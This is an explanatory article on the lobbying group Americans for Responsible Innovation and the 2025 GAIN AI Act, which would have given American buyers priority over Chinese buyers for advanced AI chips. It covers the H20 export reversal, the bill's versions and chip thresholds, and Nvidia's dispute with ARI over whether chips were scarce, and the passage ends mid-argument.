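# Americans for Responsible Innovation and the GAIN AI Act on AI chip exports

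## What is Americans for Responsible Innovation, and why were chip exports before Congress in 2025?

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) is a US nonprofit that lobbies Congress and federal agencies on artificial intelligence policy. In 2025 it campaigned for the Guaranteeing Access and Innovation for National Artificial Intelligence Act, or GAIN AI Act, a bill to make US chipmakers offer their advanced AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other "countries of concern". The Senate passed the bill in October as part of its annual defense bill. The White House and Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, opposed the GAIN AI Act. Congress left it out of the final defense law in December.

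Chip exports came before Congress in 2025 largely because the Trump administration reversed its own policy. In April it stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it agreed to let the sales resume. Members of both parties objected, but the decision belonged to the Commerce Department, and only a new law could restrict the department's choices.

### The group and its money

Brad Carson and Eric Gastfriend founded Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) in late 2023, according to the group's *Steering AI Policy in the Right Direction*. Carson, its president, is a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma who later served as under secretary of the Army and acting under secretary of defense. Gastfriend, the executive director, previously ran a digital health startup for addiction treatment. Both still held their posts in August 2026.

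In October 2023, Gastfriend was paying for the whole project himself, according to *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023), an article on the news site Semafor. Matsakis counted ARI in a wave of new AI policy groups, most with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that ranks catastrophe from AI among its top concerns. Gastfriend had co-founded an effective altruism student group at Harvard. ARI launched publicly on March 6, 2024. *Announcing Americans for Responsible Innovation* (Carson and Gastfriend, 2024) set out three areas of work: national security, present harms such as algorithmic bias, and risks that may emerge as AI improves. It listed export controls under national security, eighteen months before the GAIN AI Act appeared in the Senate's defense bill.

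ARI took in $501,673 in 2023 and had no employees, according to the tax return summarized in Cause IQ's *Americans for Responsible Innovation*. Its 2024 return, which the nonprofit data site Siviq republishes, shows revenue of $5.24 million, spending of $2.59 million and eight employees. Of that spending, $467,500 went to two outside lobbying firms. The return lists Carson as working ten hours a week without a salary. At the end of 2024, ARI was still due to receive $3.1 million in pledges and grants, and it had only about $30,000 in net assets free of donor restrictions.

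Foundations supply a good part of ARI's money. Open Philanthropy, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, recommended a grant of $3 million over two years. That is $1.5 million a year, more than half of what ARI spent in 2024. Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and ARI lists it under that name along with the Omidyar Network, Inclusive Abundance Action and individual donors, including both of ARI's founders. At the launch, Carson and Gastfriend had described a group funded by individuals, so the foundation grants are a change. ARI has kept its bar on industry money and says it accepts nothing from for-profit corporations or non-US entities.

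Carson, who co-founded ARI, also co-founded Public First Action, an advocacy group with ties to three political action committees. It had raised $80 million by June 2026, including $20 million from the AI developer Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, openly supports chip export controls. That money is not ARI's, and ARI's bar on corporate donors does not cover it.

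### What the chips do, and who licenses them

AI developers need advanced chips both to train models and to run them. Training a model means adjusting its weights, which are billions of numbers, through arithmetic that thousands of chips share for weeks or months. Running the finished model, called inference, takes more chips as more people use it. Developers now also use inference to improve models. They have a model generate many attempts at a problem and reward the good ones (reinforcement learning), give it more computation before it answers, and use its output as training data for later models. A chip that is good at inference therefore also helps to build the next model.

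The United States uses export licenses to control which foreign buyers may have such chips. To ship a controlled product to a given foreign buyer, an exporter applies for a license from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. One arm of the bureau, Export Administration, runs the controls, as its then head told the Senate Banking Committee in *Statement of Thea D. Rozman Kendler* (Kendler, 2024). Another arm handles enforcement. The underlying law lets the government restrict goods that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country", and leaves most of the choices about products and destinations to the executive branch.

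ARI's early work on chips was about this bureau's budget. In June 2024, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024) asked House appropriators to grant the $31.4 million increase that BIS had requested. ARI analyst Robusto (2024) detailed the reasons in *Bolstering National Security Via an Empowered Export Control Agency*. The bureau handled over 40,000 license requests a year, about twice as many as in 2012, with software from 2006 and 2008 and a budget that had stayed flat since 2010, adjusted for inflation.

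The budget figure is doubtful. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that BIS funding roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, and inflation explains only part of that increase. Funded positions rose from 403 to 585 over the same period. A narrower version of ARI's complaint holds, because BIS used the recent increases mainly for controls on Russia and a new office on communications supply chains, rather than for controls on chips for China. In March 2025, ARI protested when the Trump administration moved to block about $20 million of the bureau's funds. Its letter, obtained by Axios (2025), cited reports that BIS had two inspection officers for all of China.

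### From the first limits to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS first restricted exports of AI chips to China in 2022, under President Biden, and updated the rules in October 2023. The rules required a license to export chips to China if their computing power exceeded set limits. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers to stay under those limits. It does arithmetic far more slowly than the H100, which Nvidia was then selling to American developers, but its memory is fast. Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run inference, because the chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory repeatedly. A chip could therefore comply with the limits on computing power and still be very useful to an AI developer.

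Chinese buyers could also try to get American chips through third countries. In its last days, in January 2025, the Biden administration responded with the Framework for AI Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. Allied countries kept free access to US chips, non-allied countries got limited access, and adversaries got none. The same tiers applied to the unpublished weights of advanced AI models. The rule was also meant to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*. Carson called the rule "a big step forward" in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds New AI Export Control Framework*.

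The Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before companies had to comply. BIS called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic", said it would hold back American innovation, and promised a simpler replacement. Nvidia was still attacking the rule in September 2025, when it warned that the GAIN AI Act would create similar restrictions and said the old rule had been based on "doomer science fiction". ARI's response to the repeal was mild. In *Commerce to Repeal AI Export Controls, Hints at Replacement*, ARI spokesman Chris MacKenzie quoted Carson praising the old framework and asking the administration to plug the remaining leaks.

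### The H20, stopped and released

In an April 11, 2025 letter (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025), Carson told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and other Chinese firms had rushed to order about $16 billion worth of H20 chips. He asked the department to restrict the H20 in time to stop those orders. His reasons all concerned China. He argued that the chips would help its developers catch up and that withholding them would give Washington leverage in the trade dispute. Four days later, Commerce confirmed a license requirement for the H20. ARI applauded the decision, but its letter probably had little influence, since Carson himself had cited earlier signs that the administration meant to restrict the chip.

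The restriction held for three months. After Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met President Trump at the White House, the company announced on July 15 that H20 sales to China would resume, according to FDD's *Reversing Previous Restrictions, Washington Allows NVIDIA To Sell Advanced Chips to China* (2025). Nvidia said the government had assured it of licenses. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, explained the administration's reasoning in an interview that day, covered in Bloomberg Law's *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Defends Reversal of China Chip Curbs* (2025). He said the H20 was not among the "latest and greatest" chips and that selling it would take business from Huawei, the Chinese company that makes competing ones.

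In August, Trump confirmed that the US government would receive 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales to China in return for the licenses. He had asked for 20%, but Huang negotiated him down, Fortune (2025) reported. According to press reports, AMD would pay the same share on its MI308 chip. NPR's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) noted that it was unclear what law allowed this or whether the payment was a tax. In late August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that officials had voiced an "expectation" of the 15% but had published no regulation, according to Fortune (2025). When the Senate turned to its defense bill, H20 sales had political approval, but the government had not put the terms into any public rule.

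Trump called Nvidia's H20 chip "obsolete". John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objected that the H20 significantly outperformed anything Chinese firms were mass-producing, according to the committee's *Moolenaar Warns Against Undermining U.S. AI Advantage in Nvidia-China Review* (2025). Both descriptions can be true, because Nvidia's best chips were well ahead of the H20 by 2025. But the comparison that matters to a Chinese developer is with the chip it would otherwise have to use.

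Democrats also objected. Five senior senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Lutnick on July 28, according to Senator Mark Warner's office (2025). A day earlier, Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) had complained that the administration was using chip controls as leverage in trade talks with Beijing.

That complaint was awkward for ARI, which had offered trade leverage as a selling point in April. ARI dropped the idea in its next letter, dated July 28, in which the signers told Lutnick, "This is not a question of trade" (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025). Carson was the first of twenty signers, who also included Oren Cass of the conservative think tank American Compass and Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security advisor. They relied on research from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, to claim that the H20 beats even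 the H100 at inference. Tim Fist, who co-wrote that research, also signed the letter, so the technical claim and the endorsement were not independent.

The July letter also made an argument that ARI had not made in April: "More chips for China means fewer chips for the U.S." The signers reasoned that H20s use many of the same components and factories as Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation, which American firms were struggling to buy. They cited a nine-month-old article, from October 2024, for the claim that Blackwell was sold out. Still, the argument gave people who cared little about China's military a reason to object to the sales, and the GAIN AI Act would turn it into a rule.

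In August, ARI also asked three congressional committees to hold a hearing on chip smuggling. In *ARI to Congress*, MacKenzie cited a Financial Times investigation that had traced at least $1 billion worth of advanced Nvidia chips into China that year despite export controls.

### Why a chip bill went into a defense bill

Letters to Lutnick were not binding, and BIS can tighten or loosen its controls without a vote in Congress, so lawmakers who wanted a fixed rule had to pass a statute. Some had started before the reversal. In May 2025 a bipartisan group of eight House members introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require chipmakers to build location verification into their chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). But a standalone bill needs floor time in both chambers, which most bills never get.

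The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the yearly law that sets military policy and authorizes military spending. Congress has passed one every year since the early 1960s, and members attach other bills to it because they expect it to become law. An attached bill needs no floor time of its own, and after passage a president can stop it only by vetoing the whole NDAA. But the people who manage the NDAA will drop an attachment that endangers its passage.

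Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed the GAIN AI Act as an amendment to the NDAA for fiscal year 2026. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* described it as an attempt to address the H20 decision. The Senate released draft text containing the amendment in September 2025. ARI endorsed it immediately, and MacKenzie, in *Senate NDAA Includes US-First AI Chip Sales Provision*, linked it to the H20 and to the possibility that Blackwell chips might get a similar opening.

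After getting into the Senate's text, the GAIN AI Act still had to survive negotiations with the House. The armed services committees of the House and Senate each write an NDAA, and each chamber amends and passes its own. Both must then approve identical wording before the bill can go to the president. Sometimes a formal conference committee, with members from both chambers, works out the differences. In recent years the leaders of the two armed services committees have often done this in private talks instead. Either way, the negotiators produce a single text, which each chamber normally votes on as a whole. They may keep, rewrite or delete a provision that only one chamber has passed, so a provision can be removed without any member casting a recorded vote against it.

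## What would the GAIN AI Act have required of chipmakers?

Under the GAIN AI Act, a company applying for a license to sell advanced AI chips to a Chinese buyer would have had to certify that American buyers had priority. BIS would have had to deny any application without that certification. The sponsors changed the conditions several times in the fall of 2025, and some versions would have blocked far more sales than others.

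### The September amendment, step by step

Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren filed one version as Senate Amendment 3714, which appears in the Congressional Record as the *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025). It would have required a license to export advanced chips, or products containing them, to most of the world. It would also have applied the priority rules to sales to any country under a comprehensive US arms embargo, such as China, or any "country of concern".

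A chipmaker that decided to sell to a buyer in one of those countries would have to publish a notice to American buyers listing the price and quantity. Americans would then have at least 15 business days to request some or all of the chips on the same terms, and the chipmaker would have to give them priority over the foreign buyer. BIS would set up an online portal for the notices, where small buyers could combine their requests to match the full quantity on offer.

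Only then could the chipmaker make the certification in its license application. Besides the right of first refusal, it would have to certify that:

- it had no current backlog of requests from US buyers for the same chip or a comparable one;
- it could not foresee the export causing such a backlog, or reducing the production capacity available for US buyers;
- it was not giving foreign buyers better prices or terms than American ones.

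A complete certification would not have guaranteed a license, because BIS could still have refused for other reasons. SA 3714 did not define "backlog" or "comparable", and it gave the bureau 90 days to write rules for measuring a backlog and penalizing false statements. So the administration that had just reopened H20 sales would have decided how hard the certification was to make.

### Which chips the bill covered

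Total processing performance is the measure of computing power in US export rules. It equals the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The calculation ignores sparsity, a shortcut that lets chips skip zeros and inflates advertised speeds. Performance density is total processing performance divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. Using this measure stops designers from escaping the limits by splitting one powerful chip into several small ones.

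Under SA 3714, a chip counted as advanced if it met any one of these tests:

- total processing performance of at least 2,400 and performance density of at least 1.6;
- total processing performance of at least 1,600 and performance density of at least 3.2;
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect bandwidth (the speed of its links to other chips) of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700.

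Nvidia's H20 does about 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Its area is about 814 square millimeters, so its density is about 2.9, too low for the second test. Its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, also below the limit. But its memory bandwidth is about 4,000 gigabytes per second, nearly three times the threshold. The bill covers the H20 only because of the memory bandwidth test, without which Nvidia could have kept selling it to China with no certification.

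Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction'* (2025) reported that the bill would also ban exports of every chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more. That would include Nvidia's H100 (about 16,000) and B300 (about 60,000). But in SA 3714, the 4,800 figure appears only in a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion with no legal force. The House Rules Committee (2025) received a companion amendment with the same wording. The binding part of SA 3714 would have let BIS license even the strongest chips for China if the exporter could make the required certification.

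### One sale, with and without American orders waiting

Suppose a chipmaker wants to sell 50,000 chips similar to the H20 to a cloud company in Shenzhen, at $12,000 each. It publishes the price and quantity. Over the next three weeks, American startups and universities ask for 8,000 at that price, and the chipmaker fills their orders. That leaves 42,000 for the Chinese company.

If no other American order is waiting, and the sale will not cause a shortage later, the chipmaker can certify this and apply for its license. In that case, the rule has put American buyers first, delaying the Chinese company's order by three weeks and reducing it by 16%.

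Suppose that an American cloud company is also waiting for 1,000 of the chipmaker's newest chips, and that no American buyer wants the remaining 42,000 older ones. If the newest chip is "comparable" to the older one, the unfilled order counts as a backlog. The chipmaker then cannot truthfully make the required certification, and BIS must deny the license to export the 42,000 older chips.

The chipmaker could deliver the 1,000 chips and apply again. But if the shortage lasted, more American orders would probably be waiting by then, and the rule would amount to a ban until the shortage ended. How scarce the chips were in 2025 was in dispute.

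If the 42,000 chips are already in a warehouse, selling them takes no factory capacity from American customers, so the chipmaker could more easily certify that it foresees no loss of capacity. It probably could not certify this if it still has to make the chips on lines that are already full. The condition on current backlog applies in both cases.

### The text that the Senate passed

The sponsors of SA 3714 filed it, but the Senate never took it up. The Senate instead passed the GAIN AI Act as part of another amendment, which replaced the text of the whole defense bill. Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chair of the Armed Services Committee, proposed that replacement on September 4, and the Senate adopted a modified version on October 9, according to Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 3748 to Senate Bill 2296* (2025). The Senate then passed the defense bill 77–20, and LegiScan's *US SB2296*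 (2025) lists the GAIN AI Act among the bill's short titles.

The version that passed would also have required exporters to affirm that foreign buyers would not use the chips to compete with Americans outside the buyers' home markets, according to the law firm Baker Botts' *"America First" for AI Chips*. SA 3714 lacked this condition. Tom's Hardware reported that the draft the Senate released on September 2 already included it.

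The condition could have mattered as much as the backlog. Alibaba, for example, competes with American companies to sell cloud computing in Southeast Asia, and a chipmaker would have had to vouch for what Alibaba would do with the chips after delivery. The condition could have effectively banned sales to a customer like that even with no American orders waiting. A Chinese company that sold only in China would have had less trouble.

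Accounts of the passed text also differ on which exports the priority rules covered. MacKenzie, in *Senate Passes GAIN AI Act in the NDAA*, described a rule about sales to "countries of concern". Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025) described a duty on major chipmakers that export from the United States and mentioned no such limit. *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared the act to the AI Diffusion Rule, which had covered most of the world.

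### The standalone bills

The sponsors narrowed several provisions when they turned the amendment into standalone bills. Representatives John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi introduced H.R. 5885, the U.S. House of Representatives' *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on October 31. Banks, Warren and four other senators introduced S. 3150, the U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), on November 6.

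| | SA 3714 | H.R. 5885 | S. 3150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyers who come second to Americans | Those in arms-embargoed countries, or in countries that host or intend to host a military or intelligence facility linked to one | Those located in a listed country, or with headquarters or an ultimate parent company there | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Time for Americans to respond | 15 business days | 15 days | 15 business days |
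| Meaning of "backlog" | No definition | Documented requests that the seller cannot fill within normal lead times | Same as H.R. 5885 |
| Commercial data | Seller must publish price and quantity | BIS decides what the seller must disclose | Seller need not publish prices, contract terms, delivery schedules or customers' names |
| Chips not designed or marketed for data centers | Included | Excluded | Excluded |
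| License exemption for "trusted United States persons" | No | Yes | Yes |

The House bill, H.R. 5885, would hold exporters to nearly the same conditions as the Senate bill, although it looks the mildest. Exporters would have to certify only that they gave Americans a right of first refusal, but the bill's definition of that right includes requirements that the exporter have no backlog, foresee no backlog or loss of capacity, and give foreigners no better terms.

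Both bills replaced the vague term "country of concern" with a fixed list of the countries in groups D:5 and E of the export rules, plus Hong Kong and Macau. The list includes China, Cuba, Syria, North Korea and Iran, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site on government contracting. The bills also applied the priority rules to Chinese-owned companies elsewhere. For example, a chipmaker supplying a Chinese company's data center in Japan would need no license under SA 3714, but would need both a license and the certification under the later bills.

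The new definition of a backlog would have allowed more sales. A request counts only if a purchase order, contract or similar document sets out the quantity, price and delivery time, and only if the seller has missed or will miss "commercially standard" lead times. Suppose the American cloud company in the invented sale ordered its 1,000 chips four months ago and the normal wait is six months. If the seller will deliver within those six months, there is no backlog. But neither bill specifies how to measure a normal wait. If a shortage pushed every customer's wait to a year, a chipmaker could argue that a year had become standard.

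S. 3150 is stricter about which chips are comparable. Two chips count as comparable if they use a substantially similar production process, infrastructure or supply, even if one is much more powerful. That would make it harder for Nvidia to argue that an American order for Blackwell chips was unrelated to an H20 sale. The House bill leaves "comparable" undefined.

Under the standalone bills, an exporter would also have had to consider only the 12 months after the export, using material information it already had, including what it had told investors. So a chipmaker that had told shareholders it had sold out for the year could hardly have certified that it foresaw no shortage.

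The protection for commercial data in S. 3150 addressed an objection to SA 3714, which would have shown competitors the price and size of every planned sale to China. But it also weakened the right of first refusal, because American buyers asking about the chips would not know what the Chinese customer had agreed to pay. S. 3150 also dropped the wording that let them buy on the same terms, so they would have had to rely on the separate ban on giving foreigners better terms. The House bill kept the right to buy on the terms of the offer.

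Both bills would also require American buyers to take "material steps" to complete their purchase within 15 business days of requesting the chips. BIS would write rules on when a foreign sale could go ahead because an American request was not in good faith or had stalled. SA 3714 had no such provision, so a competitor could have tried to hold up a sale by requesting chips it did not mean to buy.

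The data-center limit excluded consumer products. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, has memory bandwidth of about 1,790 gigabytes per second, enough to count as advanced under SA 3714. S. 3150 also exempted from the priority rules chips that a company designs and makes only for its own use.

### An exemption for American companies abroad

One part of the standalone bills would have loosened export controls. A "trusted United States person" could have shipped advanced chips to any country not on the list without the licenses that certain existing rules require, as long as it kept ownership and control of the chips once they were running. Large American cloud companies with data centers abroad would have been the obvious beneficiaries.

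To qualify for the exemption, a company would need security measures against theft and diversion, and an annual audit or attestation. It could not put more than half of its total computing power outside the United States, and owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10% of the company. S. 3150 added a preference for chips from factories that support the revival of American chipmaking. The two bills would exempt companies from partly different sections of the export rules, so negotiators would have had to settle which licenses the exemption removed.

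### Did the bill restrict exports to allies?

ARI said the bill did not restrict exports to partners and allies. That is nearly true of S. 3150 and H.R. 5885, which require new licenses only for buyers with ties to listed countries and make it easier for trusted American companies to export everywhere else.

The amendment SA 3714 would have required a license for every destination outside country groups A:4, A:5 and A:6 of the export rules. Those groups cover Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Europe, so Tom's Hardware overstated the reach of this version when it wrote that Americans would come before buyers in Europe and Britain. But the groups leave out the Philippines, which is a treaty ally, and partners such as Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Exports to some of these places already needed licenses, but SA 3714 would have written the requirement into law, so BIS could not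 have lifted it.

The "country of concern" clause could have put these countries behind American buyers, which a license requirement alone would not have done. The clause covered any country that the Director of National Intelligence judged to be hosting, or intending to host, a military or intelligence facility associated with an arms-embargoed country. Djibouti, for example, has a Chinese naval base as well as an American one. A partner could therefore have been put behind American buyers because of an intelligence assessment of its intentions, and chipmakers might have had trouble predicting which countries the clause would cover next.

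In September, ARI's MacKenzie wrote that chipmakers would have to fill American orders before selling advanced chips "abroad". By October, he had narrowed this to sales to countries of concern.

### The Commerce Department's version, January 2026

In January 2026, a month after Congress left the GAIN AI Act out of the defense law, the Commerce Department added a similar supply test to its own rules while opening the Chinese market to stronger chips. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had presumed it would deny licenses for chips like Nvidia's H200. From January 15, it would review applications case by case for chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Centre Law Group's *BIS Opens Door for Nvidia H200 & AMD MI325X Exports to China*. The H200, at about 16,000 and 4,800, is under both limits, but the B300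 is not.

The rule in the Federal Register (2026) requires an applicant to certify, with supporting data, that the United States has enough of the product for the export not to delay American orders. These include "existing or new orders" for any of the company's "advanced-node integrated circuits", a wider group than the "comparable" chips in the bill. The applicant must also state how many units it has shipped in the United States. According to Centre Law Group, it must also confirm that the export will not divert manufacturing capacity.

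The January rule is stricter than the bill in one respect, because it counts any delay to an American order, even if the customer still gets its chips within a normal lead time. But the export has to cause the delay, whereas under SA 3714 an existing backlog would have blocked the sale whatever its cause. In the invented sale, a chipmaker with 42,000 finished chips in a warehouse might satisfy the January rule while an American customer waited for a newer model, because shipping the old chips would not make that customer wait longer. If the chipmaker still had to make the chips on production lines already at capacity, it would probably fail both tests.

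The January rule also has no public notice and no three-week period in which Americans can claim the chips. BIS still presumes that it will deny exports to Chinese-headquartered companies outside China, so the rule treats their sites there more harshly than sites in China. BIS can also drop the supply test on its own, because the test is a rule and not a statute.

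## Why did ARI back the bill, and how did Nvidia and other critics answer?

ARI argued that AI chips were scarce, so every chip Nvidia made for China left fewer for Americans. Nvidia replied that its American customers were already getting what they ordered. In the fall of 2025 Nvidia was probably right about its older chips, the H100 and H200, which it had in stock. ARI had a better case on Blackwell, the newest generation. That case became much stronger in early 2026, when the makers of chips and memory ran out of spare capacity.

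### ARI's case

In a letter on September 9, 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025) and the think tank American Compass asked senators to keep the GAIN AI Act in the defense bill. Brad Carson signed for ARI and Oren Cass for American Compass.

Their main argument was about manufacturing. An AI chip combines a processor with stacks of fast memory, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), in a step called advanced packaging. Carson and Cass wrote that packaging capacity was limited, and cited analysts who expected the bottleneck to last through 2028. Nvidia's chips for China need the same memory and packaging lines, so Carson and Cass repeated the warning from ARI's July letter that more chips for China would mean fewer for Americans. MacKenzie pointed out in *ARI, American Compass Urge Senate to Keep GAIN AI Act in NDAA* that Nvidia was also developing a stronger chip for China, the Blackwell-based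 B30A.

Carson and Cass added that shortages hurt small buyers most, because backlogs push startups and universities to the back of the queue. They gave no figures for how long those buyers waited. Most advanced chips go to a few giant cloud companies, according to American Action Forum's *The GAIN AI Act in Context*. A startup waiting for Blackwell chips was therefore mostly behind other American buyers, and the bill would not have moved it ahead of them.

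The security argument was that advanced chips have both military and civilian uses, and that a country with less computing power will fall behind in AI. In late October, as President Trump discussed chip sales with China's president, Xi Jinping, a group that included former security officials signed a similar appeal to congressional leaders. The signers included Matt Pottinger, Chris McGuire and David Feith, who had all worked on the National Security Council, according to MacKenzie's *National Security Leaders Urge Congress to Pass GAIN AI Act*. Carson, who also signed, said "the solution is easy: sell the chips to U.S. labs first".

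Carson had gone further in September, saying that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that the United States cannot use. That is true only if an American would otherwise have bought the chip, or another made with the same parts and factory time. Most of the dispute with Nvidia was about whether Americans would have done so.

### Nvidia's answer

Nvidia denied that its sales abroad left American customers short of chips. In a September 2 statement on X, reprinted by the financial news site TipRanks, it said it had enough H100s and H200s "to satisfy every order without delay" and called the idea that H20 sales had reduced its supply of other chips "categorically false". Later that week, the company said that the bill was meant to solve "a problem that does not exist" and that it never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world, according to Malaya's *Nvidia says GAIN AI Act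 would restrict competition* (2025).

Nvidia also compared the bill to the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden-era limits on chip exports to most countries. In January 2025 the company had attacked that rule as an attempt "to rig market outcomes". In December its chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the GAIN AI Act "even more detrimental to the United States", according to TechRadar's *Nvidia boss Jensen Huang steers Trump, Congress against AI chip limits*.

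The comparison has some basis, because the September amendment, like the Diffusion Rule, would have required licenses for much of the world. But the Diffusion Rule also limited how much computing power many countries could buy, which the bill did not. By the time Huang spoke, the sponsors had also introduced standalone versions that required new licenses only for buyers tied to listed countries. Those versions seem unlikely to have done more damage than the Diffusion Rule.

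### Were chips scarce in 2025?

ARI's evidence of a shortage was weak. Carson and Cass cited an October 2024 report that Nvidia had sold out of Blackwell chips for the next 12 months. Those 12 months were nearly over when they wrote, and a full order book for a newly launched product is a poor guide to supply a year later.

ARI also quoted Huang as telling investors in August 2025, "Everything's sold out." Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says its H100/H200 GPUs are not sold out* (2025) gives his words as "The buzz is, everything is sold out." Huang then described cloud companies renting capacity from each other and startups scrambling for it, so he was talking at least partly about rentals, which ARI's shortened quotation left out. ARI's October release repeated the short version and misdated the August call to "last month".

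Nvidia drew the same distinction in its September statement. It said its cloud partners could rent out every H100 and H200 they had running, but it could still fill new orders for the chips. Both can be true if cloud companies have nowhere to plug in more chips, though Tom's Hardware thought the two claims contradicted each other. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* (2025) quoted Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, describing that situation on an October earnings call. Microsoft had not been short of chips in the past few years, she said: "We were short the space or the power." Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said a day later that the bottleneck might be power and might at some point move to chips.

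Later figures support Nvidia on the older chips. According to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), Nvidia's combined sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 127,000 a year later, and it reportedly held 700,000 unsold H200s in late 2025. But the typical price of renting an H200 rose during 2025 from about $3.20 to about $4.00 an hour, although rental prices normally fall as a chip ages. Startups that rent computing power still faced a shortage, even though Nvidia had chips to sell.

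Nvidia said that H20 sales did not reduce the supply of Blackwell chips, but it did not say that customers could get them without waiting. In late 2025, it reportedly had unfilled orders for 3.6 million Blackwell chips.

The technology analyst Paul Triolo argued that waits of several months may be normal for advanced chips rather than a sign of a shortage, and that high demand for cloud rentals does not show that Nvidia is unable to supply new chips, according to Transformer. But Gregory Allen, of the Washington think tank CSIS, argued that since 2022 customers had wanted more Nvidia chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make, so any chip sold to China would have meant one fewer for another customer.

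Allen's claim is too broad, since 700,000 H200s were unsold. He probably had the better argument on Blackwell, though. TSMC told investors in the fall of 2025 that its advanced packaging capacity was sold out into 2026. When the packaging lines are full, customers have to queue, and an extra chip for China can lengthen their wait.

Nvidia also argued that there was no evidence of American buyers failing to get high-end chips on time, according to Tom's Hardware. ARI's MacKenzie said AI companies were not complaining in public because Nvidia could "move you to the back of the line". That is plausible, but companies would have been just as quiet if their chips had been arriving on time.

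### The shortage of 2026

In July 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there were more than enough chips for the next couple of years. The trade lawyer Thomas Howell relied on this remark in a CSIS commentary arguing that the bill addressed a nonexistent problem. Kratsios' forecast failed within months. According to the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, the bottleneck shifted from data centers in 2025 to chip production by early 2026 (Nishball, Cheang and Fong, 2026, *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*).

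Even Nvidia's own researchers could not get enough chips. Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president who leads one of its research groups, said he had asked Huang for more and was told they were already sold. "We're all supply constrained," he told Goldman (2026) in *Even Nvidia's own research teams can't get enough GPUs*.

The Institute for Progress made the most detailed attempt to work out how much sales to China reduce the supply of chips for American buyers. It studied the H200, which the Trump administration had opened to China in January 2026. It found only weak public evidence that selling existing stock to China took chips from Americans, because few Americans were buying H200s at the going price. The evidence was strong for chips that Nvidia had yet to make. All three big makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) had sold out their 2026 capacity, and one of them, Micron, said it could meet only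 half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory. Nvidia also reportedly moved production capacity from H200s to its next generation, Vera Rubin, in early March to meet American demand.

The institute also estimated the size of the loss. An H200 uses six stacks of HBM, and a B200, one of the Blackwell chips, uses eight stacks of the same type. The memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. Each B200 does about 2.3 times as much arithmetic as an H200, so the United States would lose about 1.7 times the computing power that China gained. This is an upper limit, because it assumes that memory makers cannot increase production and that B200 production is limited by the supply of memory.

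The institute is not neutral, since one of its researchers had signed ARI's July letter on the H20. But its finding on existing stock helps Nvidia's case, and its evidence on capacity comes largely from the manufacturers.

The distinction between stock and new production also helps explain the 2025 argument. When Nvidia sold H20s it had already made, American customers lost nothing unless they wanted those same chips. Making large numbers of new H20s would have required memory and packaging that could have gone into Blackwell chips.

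Small buyers needed financing as well as more chips, because a right to buy before a Chinese company does is of little use to a startup that cannot afford the chips. By mid-2026 financing had become one of the most significant obstacles to wider access, according to Nishball and colleagues. Lenders preferred to fund computing clusters that a large company had agreed to rent for five years. The few suppliers still offering one-year rentals sometimes demanded the whole price in advance.

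### Would the bill have cost Nvidia anything without a shortage?

Carson and Cass wrote that if chips were as plentiful as Nvidia claimed, the company could easily meet American demand and then sell to China, so the bill should cause it no difficulty. This argument works only if exporters could easily make the required certification whenever there was no shortage, and under the September text they often could not.

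The main problem was the ban on selling while Americans had unfilled orders. Four days before ARI's letter, John Neuffer, who heads the Semiconductor Industry Association, warned congressional leaders that the bill might treat ordinary production time as a backlog, because manufacturers make many chips to order (Neuffer, 2025). Suppose Americans order 100,000 chips a month and each order takes six months to make and deliver. The chipmaker will always have unfilled orders for 600,000 chips, even if it delivers every order on time. If those orders count as a backlog, the company can never sell to China.

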